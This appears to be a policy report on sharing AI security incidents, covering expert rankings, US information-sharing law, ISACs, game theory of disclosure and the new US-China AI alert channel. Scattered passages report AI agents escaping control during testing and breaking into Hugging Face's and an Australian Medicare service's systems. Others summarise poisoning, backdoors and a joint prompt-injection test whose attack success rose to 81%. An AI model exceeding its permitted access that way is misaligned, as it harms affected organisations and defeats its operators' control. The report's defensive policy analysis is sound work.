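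The ranking began with five interviews, followed by a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects from 1 to 5 for importance. The researchers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. Seven other experts scored how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted existing efforts. The formula was:

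cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The second and sixth places belong to different proposals, which the paper merged under one heading along with a third.

| Proposal | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share intelligence about threats with AI laboratories | 46.75 (second) | 0.14 |
| A body for sharing across industry and government, such as an AI-ISAC | 37.89 (seventh) | 0.08 |
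| Recommended protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 (sixth) |

The experts considered intelligence from governments more important than an AI-ISAC, and the protocols came out as much better value, so the experts did not rank an AI-ISAC second.

A single expert's score could have changed even these positions. Experts could skip projects, and the AI-ISAC's average of 37.89 is possible only if nine of the 14 scored it. If one of the nine had given it a 5 instead of a 4, its average would have risen by 90 / 9 = 10 points and it would have ranked first. The ranking is good evidence that these experts thought sharing worthwhile, but we can't learn much from it about which kind of sharing should come first.

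Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for the testing company Irregular, which helped design the interviews and workshop, and that two of the three co-founded it and own shares. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents. RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The paper lists which of its recommendations match the two companies' products, and incident sharing isn't among them, so the conflicts of interest matter less here than they do for, say, its ranking of security testing.

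### Legal protection and its gaps

A company that reports a flaw may give evidence to people who want to sue it. The main US remedy is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an essay from a Washington think tank, explains that regulators cannot use information shared under the Act against the company that shared it, and that nobody can obtain it through a freedom of information request. The Act gives the strongest protection from lawsuits to companies that use the Department of Homeland Security's designated channels.

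The Act has depended on temporary extensions since its original term ended in September 2025. Companies went without its protections for more than six weeks that autumn and for a few days early in 2026. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the Act through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). On 8 December the House of Representatives introduced a spending bill with another short extension (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

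Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, is the main obstacle to a longer renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he won't support one without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to take over the committee in 2027. She has co-sponsored a bill to renew the Act for ten years, so a long renewal looks more likely then.

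It is unclear how much sharing would stop without the Act. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer's guess that expiry would reduce the flow of threat information by "maybe" 80 to 90%. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the essay and leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call in October 2026 that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty may have put off new participants. That is a notable admission from someone who wants the Act renewed, but it doesn't refute the staffer's guess, because temporary extensions kept the protections in force for most of the year.

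Legal protection doesn't guarantee that companies will share. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated programme fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, even though the Act was in force throughout.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers AI. According to CNAS, the department's guidance on the Act, last updated in November 2025, doesn't mention AI. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would like Congress to mention distillation explicitly. A developer could then safely warn its rivals about the pattern of questions that revealed someone was copying its model.

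Rivals who exchange information also have to worry about competition law. The Act exempts exchanges of threat information, but does not let companies fix prices or compare their future business plans. Two developers could compare the addresses behind fraudulent accounts, but they would have a much weaker legal defence if they agreed to postpone their next models until both had repaired a shared flaw.

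Companies and officials also need somewhere to talk in private. Until March 2025 they could use the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, whose meetings were exempt from the rules that make government advisory committees meet in public. The Department of Homeland Security then abolished the council, and in early 2026 it was still preparing a replacement, ANCHOR-CI.

### Reputation, secrets, leaks and overload

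A promise not to sue doesn't help a company that fears embarrassment. The usual remedy is to send reports through an intermediary that removes the sender's name, as NASA does for pilots. This works well when there are thousands of possible senders. But if a group has only five developers, each reader of an anonymous report knows it came from one of the other four, and technical details may reveal which one. The intermediary could wait until it has several similar reports and publish them together, but the delay would make the warning less useful.

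Trade secrets are easier to protect, because a useful warning seldom needs to reveal how a company built its model. The Rotterdam company reported a dataset and an error rate, but not its training methods. Two companies can also use private set intersection, which finds the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. OpenAI and Hugging Face might have used it in July to compare the server names and accounts in their logs.

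Attackers can learn about a flaw from a leaked report before anyone has repaired it. If 50 members receive a report and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Sending it only to the ten members who use the affected product reduces the chance to about 10%. The organisation that collects the reports is a target too. In January 2024 intruders broke into a system at CISA that held chemical plants' security plans, though the agency found no evidence that they had taken any. Gekker and colleagues recommend treating a sharing system as a high-value asset, with tiers of access and enforceable rules about how members use what they receive.

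Too many reports can be as bad as too few. An analyst who receives 200 alerts a day would need almost 17 hours to spend five minutes on each. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat information and found that these users cared more about saving analysts' time than about catching every threat. A sharing body can help by checking reports, removing duplicates and sending members only what concerns their own software, but it needs staff to do this. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA has been issuing fewer alerts and that NIST now adds background information to only some of the flaws it lists. Daniel blames cuts in staff and money for both.

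### Does AI need its own ISAC?

IT-ISAC, which already shares threat information within the information technology industry, has resisted the US government's plan for an AI-ISAC. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues that AI is only one of many tools that attackers use. Nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing, and companies need advice that ranks all the threats to their industry together. ISACs already discuss AI threats, exchange reports with each other and have trusted ways to receive sensitive information from the government. Officials can share what they know about AI threats through those channels today.

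IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome because a new centre could compete with it for members and influence, but its argument is still a good one when applied to attacks that use AI. A bank has to stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, and a second centre would give the bank's analysts another set of alerts to read.

The case for relying on existing channels is weaker for attacks on AI systems. Gekker and colleagues argue that these channels were not designed to collect AI incidents from competing laboratories and pass the lessons on to everyone who uses the laboratories' models. A few developers have most of the relevant knowledge, and few analysts understand both machine learning and security. Some evidence is visible only to a developer. CNAS points out that Anthropic discovered through its own monitoring that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude for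 an espionage campaign in 2025. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a dedicated AI threat fusion center.

An AI group inside an existing ISAC could meet most of these needs at a lower cost than a new ISAC. IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, and Gekker and colleagues would accept an "equivalent body" instead of a new one. The group would need analysts who can test a model for a backdoor, and it would have to send warnings to hospitals and ministries as well as technology companies. It would also need the leading developers to report their incidents, including the embarrassing ones. If they would report to a new ISAC but not to IT-ISAC, the new one would be worth its cost.

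## How far can allies and rivals cooperate on AI security?

Governments have the same reasons as companies to keep quiet about a flaw, and they may also want to use it. An intelligence service that learns how to make a foreign ministry's AI assistant leak files can read that ministry's negotiating drafts. Allies have still shared a good deal about AI security. In September 2026, even the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, though by early December neither had published how this would work.

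### Why governments hold back

In the best-known case of a government keeping a software flaw to itself, the US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after somebody stole the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used it to spread the WannaCry malware to about 150 countries, disrupting British hospitals and many other victims.

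Later that year the US government published its rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. Agencies weigh the flaw's value for spying against the harm if someone else finds it. China's rules, in force since September 2021, require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. They also forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who found a flaw in a Portuguese company's network product could therefore tell the company but not the Dutch national CSIRT.

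Keeping an AI flaw secret can backfire. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so a government that keeps a planted-instruction attack secret to use against a rival may leave its own ministries exposed to it.

A warning also reveals what the sender can detect. If the Dutch team told Beijing about the 300 poisoned pages an hour after somebody posted them, Beijing would learn that the Dutch watch that collection closely. When the sender caused the incident, sending a warning also means admitting fault. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions such a case between allies. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.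 Australia could probably accept that explanation, but a rival government might not believe that the intrusion was an accident.

Competition gives governments another reason not to share information. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. An official who believes that will hesitate to send China a test that would help its developers fix their models.

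### When sharing pays

Suppose countries A and B use the same AI model, and each finds one flaw a year that the other has missed. A country that receives a warning gains 5 points. The country that sends it loses 2 points, because it gives up a way to spy and reveals something about its methods. The table lists A's result first.

| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
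| A keeps quiet | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is 2 points better off keeping quiet, and the same is true for B. So both keep quiet and get 0 points each, when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The calculation changes if the countries expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each shares until it catches the other keeping quiet, and then stops for good. If silence is always noticed, sharing is the better choice for both when

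(b − c) / (1 − p) ≥ b, which simplifies to p ≥ c / b

- b is the value of a warning to the recipient, here 5.
- c is the cost to the sender, here 2.
- p is the chance that the arrangement survives from one year to the next.

With these numbers, p must be at least 40%. But A often can't tell that B knew about a flaw and said nothing. If A notices B's silence with probability q each time, the condition becomes p × q × (b − c) ≥ c × (1 − p). Two countries with a 90% chance of continuing need to catch only about 7% of silences. With a 60% chance, they need to catch 44%, a rate that seems optimistic for two governments that hide their intelligence work from each other.

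Whether rivals can share a warning depends on its subject as much as on their relationship. If a flaw is so useful for spying that a country loses 6 points by disclosing it, repeated dealings can't make sharing worthwhile, because both countries end up worse off when both share. If the warning concerns a poisoned public dataset that both countries' developers use, the loss might be 0.5 points, and even a 10% chance of the relationship lasting would be enough to sustain sharing. The points are invented, but the ranking is probably right. Rivals should find it easiest to exchange warnings about tampered public data and runaway agents, and hardest to exchange unpatched flaws in products that their targets use.

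### What different groups of countries have done

| Group | Main work relevant to AI security | Legally binding? | Includes China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Shared intelligence and detailed technical guidance | No | No |
| G7 and OECD | A code of conduct for developers and common reporting forms | No | No |
| EU | Security and reporting laws, and a network of national CSIRTs | Yes | No |
| National AI institutes | Joint tests of models and agents | No | No |
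| United Nations | Norms for states in cyberspace and a directory of contacts | No | Yes |

The Five Eyes countries have exchanged intelligence since the 1940s, so each can be fairly sure the arrangement will outlast any single disagreement. This is probably why their agencies could agree on detailed advice about AI agents, and on the joint warning of June 2026, more easily than a larger group would have.

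The G7's 2023 code of conduct asks AI developers to protect their models' weights and share information about incidents. Since 2025 companies have been able to report through the OECD on how they follow the code, but they write these reports themselves and can stop at any time. EU members have accepted duties that regulators can enforce, which was possible because they already had common courts and a common market to protect.

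The United Nations has the widest membership, but its commitments are the vaguest. In 2015 the General Assembly endorsed 11 voluntary norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace. One encourages responsible reporting of security flaws, and another asks states to respond to requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack. More than 100 countries have joined a UN directory, opened in 2024, that lists their contacts for serious cyber incidents. A Portuguese official with no contacts in Tokyo could use it to warn Japan about the poisoned pages.

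China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, a position foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A detailed UN agreement on AI security therefore looks unlikely while Trump is in office.

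### Joint tests by the AI institutes

Ten governments, including Kenya, Singapore and the EU, founded a network of public AI institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Testing suits cooperation because the institutes can exchange methods without revealing what their governments' intelligence services know.

In January 2025, the American and British institutes reported a joint test of planted instructions. They used AgentDojo, a public set of exercises in which an agent encounters hostile text while handling simulated email, travel, chat or banking tasks. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's newest models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institutes' experts then developed new attacks on some of the simulated office tasks and tested them on others they had set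 aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate check, trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

The method is still useful, though the model is long out of date. A government that had run only the public attacks would have thought the agent about seven times as hard to hijack as it was. A larger American team might have found the same attacks, so the test doesn't show that two countries were needed. But a country with three testers might only be able to get a realistic result by using another institute's attacks.

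The wider network ran a third exercise in 2025, with participants from nine members, including France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led work on cyber security. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests consistently. Without consistent methods, Kenya could not rely on a test run in Singapore. Because the exercise focused on methods, its results are a poor guide to which models are safest.

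### Proposals for closer cooperation

The essay *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, which appeared on the OECD's site in May 2026, proposes four building blocks for work through the G7 and the OECD:

- Shared benchmarks and test environments for poisoning, planted instructions, jailbreaks and flaws in agents.
- Better channels for passing on AI flaws, including attack techniques and fixes.
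- Common reference points for secure design, such as threat models and standards for protecting weights.
- Regular exchanges between governments, companies and researchers.

The first is the easiest to start, and the institutes already do some of it. The second faces all the reasons for silence described above, and the essay doesn't explain how to overcome them. The essay also gives no budget or deadlines, and its views are not necessarily the OECD's.

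*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) argues for adapting existing cyber diplomacy to AI. Rice and Lindsey Curtet wrote it for the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and for the Paris Call, an initiative on security in cyberspace that dates from 2018. The experts they consulted expected AI to make attacks faster and more frequent and to let more people carry them out, without much changing what attackers want or the damage they do. If so, most of the rules and institutions that states have developed over two decades still apply. The report therefore proposes a five-step method for checking whether existing cyber security frameworks can handle an AI risk before anyone writes new ones.

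In cyber diplomacy, states have agreed that international law applies to what they do with computers, and small groups set up for a specific task have cooperated well. But global negotiations are slow, frameworks overlap, and few states face consequences for breaking their promises.

The 2026 intrusions fit Rice and Lindsey Curtet's forecast fairly well. The AI agents worked quickly and in large numbers, but they mostly took familiar things, such as passwords, keys and data. The argument is weaker for attacks on AI systems, which Rice and Lindsey Curtet did not set out to cover. A national CSIRT, for example, may need extra staff before it can handle a report about a backdoored model.

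### The alert channel between the United States and China

On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He hoped to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although China had long wanted to reopen that issue. A subject as narrow as incident notification should make agreement easier.

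China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up the channel and continue the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The governments promise the next exchange "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

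ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum would be separate from the AI safety agreement and might matter more if one side mistook an AI accident for a military attack.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

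The two leaders discussed AI on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that both sides agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how that pledge will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The pledge concerns armed forces' use of AI, so it doesn't create or define the alert channel.

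The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may count as the promised November exchange, since Bessent had said that their meeting there would advance the dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials or said that the channel was working. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes noted that public statements had not defined the threshold, the staffing or the response. Each of these would matter if, for example, AI agents that an American company was testing escaped on a Saturday and broke into a Chinese hospital supplier.

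Someone first has to decide whether a break-in is serious enough to report. A threshold of "any loss of control" might have produced more than 80 notices from OpenAI alone, if California's allegation is right, while "a threat to national security" might exclude the hospital supplier's case and even the July break-in at Hugging Face. The governments could avoid some of this argument by listing examples of reportable incidents, such as an agent gaining administrator access to a system in the other country.

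Each government also needs an office that can send and receive warnings at any hour. Bessent and He have led the talks, but neither side has named one. The sender also has to know about the incident, and OpenAI took about nine days to discover that the agents inside Hugging Face were its own. A Chinese victim would have spent those days facing an unexplained attack from American servers. A law requiring companies to alert their own government quickly might shorten the delay more than a faster channel between the two governments would.

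The next step is just as unclear. China might ask for the company's logs, which could reveal how its model works, or demand that the company stop all testing. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could misread a technical accident as an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before anything goes wrong. Starting with a monthly test message would take little effort and would show whether the other side answers.

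### A nuclear precedent and a cyber one

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing to other countries for two days, and acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. By September states had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a looser arrangement for cyber incidents, which included sending notices about them through the centres they already used for messages about nuclear weapons.

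| | Nuclear convention, 1986 | US–Russian cyber agreement, 2013 | US–China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message | A release of radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety | A cyber incident that worries either government | An "AI incident", not defined |
| How quickly | At once | No fixed deadline | No published deadline |
| What to report | Time, place, cause, likely course and protective measures | No fixed list | Not published |
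| Who answers | Named contacts in each country and at the UN's nuclear agency, at all hours | The nuclear centres, and a phone line between senior officials | Not published |

The convention has a clear trigger and a round-the-clock contact, but it still depends on governments being willing to use it. Japan was in contact with the UN's nuclear agency on the first day of the Fukushima accident in 2011. But in the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that most analyses traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source, and no state has admitted to the release.

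The cyber channel's best-known use came in October 2016, when the Obama administration sent Russia a warning about interference in the American election. Stolen emails continued to appear until the vote. American officials saw no attack on the vote count, but nobody can tell whether the warning prevented one. The episode also shows that governments may use such a line to accuse each other, which is different from admitting an accident.

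A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

Countries can cooperate more easily on radiation than on AI because neighbours can measure radiation themselves, so q, the chance that they notice a country's silence about an accident, is high. A backdoor or an escaped agent may leave traces only in one company's logs. The US–China channel will therefore need a partial substitute for the Swedish monitors that detected Chernobyl, such as technical details precise enough for the recipient to check against its own records. In the hospital supplier case, a list of server addresses would be enough and would reveal little about the American model.

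### Countries with few security staff

Most governments have few people looking for security flaws, so they are not deciding whether to reveal flaws or keep them secret. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, 15% of respondents in Europe and North America lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyber attack on critical infrastructure, compared with 36% in Africa and 42% in Latin America.

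Countries with few security specialists have the most to gain from common standards. A ministry with two specialists can't test an AI assistant against thousands of planted instructions, but it can write a recognised standard into its contract and ask for another country's test results. Warnings also help, but an alert that doesn't explain why a model is suspicious may only take up time that the one available specialist needed to install a security update.

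In return, partners usually ask for a contact who answers at any hour, reports of the country's own incidents, and a promise to keep shared information secret. Staffing a contact desk for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people on 35-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness. If ten small countries ran the desk together, each would have to supply only half a person, but they would need to trust one another with early warnings and agree on who may call a minister at night.

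Small countries can also contribute, for example by providing testers who work in languages other than English. An attack that fails in English may work in another language, and the AI institutes' joint exercises have included tests in Kiswahili. A country that contributes such testers has more bargaining power over which problems the group works on.

Emergency help often comes after the damage. In spring 2022, criminals attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies so severely that the president declared a national emergency. The United States announced $25 million in cyber security aid in March 2023. The EU tries to arrange help in advance through its Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of vetted private companies that member states and some non-EU countries can call on during a large incident. The reserve was designed for ordinary cyber attacks, so a country that wants help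 with a backdoored AI model should ask beforehand whether any of those companies can examine it.

Companies could also help, and more than 100 of them signed an open letter in August 2026. But an open letter isn't a contract, and a ministry under attack needs a named engineer it can call. Free help can also make a country more dependent on the supplier, so a ministry that accepts free monitoring from the company behind its AI assistant should make sure it can move its logs to another provider.

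### The case for national control

Some governments have reasonable worries about relying on foreign suppliers or foreign warnings, and would rather not do so at all. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's agreement. The chip restrictions of November 2026 covered overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, so a supplier's government can cut off access to services as well as goods. A ministry that runs its own model on its own machines can decide when to update it, who reads the logs, and whether it keeps working during a diplomatic dispute.

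Full independence is extremely expensive because it includes making the chips. China is trying to build its own, and Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying so, but if a country as large and rich as China finds this hard, Portugal won't manage it.

A more realistic version is for a country to download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, as Hugging Face did to investigate the July break-in. The country would control the hardware but not how the model was trained. If the developer's training data included the poisoned treaty pages, the country's copy will contain the same backdoor as every other copy. It may also follow the same planted instructions.

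Governments easily underestimate the cost of security staff. Keeping two analysts on duty at all hours takes about ten people. At €80,000 a year per analyst, that costs €800,000 a year for a country that runs its own system, or €80,000 per country if ten countries share one. A government that saves money by employing one analyst during office hours only could have full control of its system but find it easier to break into than the foreign one it replaced.

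For a small amount of very sensitive work, such as the drafts for a fisheries negotiation, the extra expense may well be worth it. For ordinary correspondence, a shared service with a good contract is probably safer. Either way, the ministry would want the warning from Rotterdam, because its own model may have been trained on the same 300 pages.
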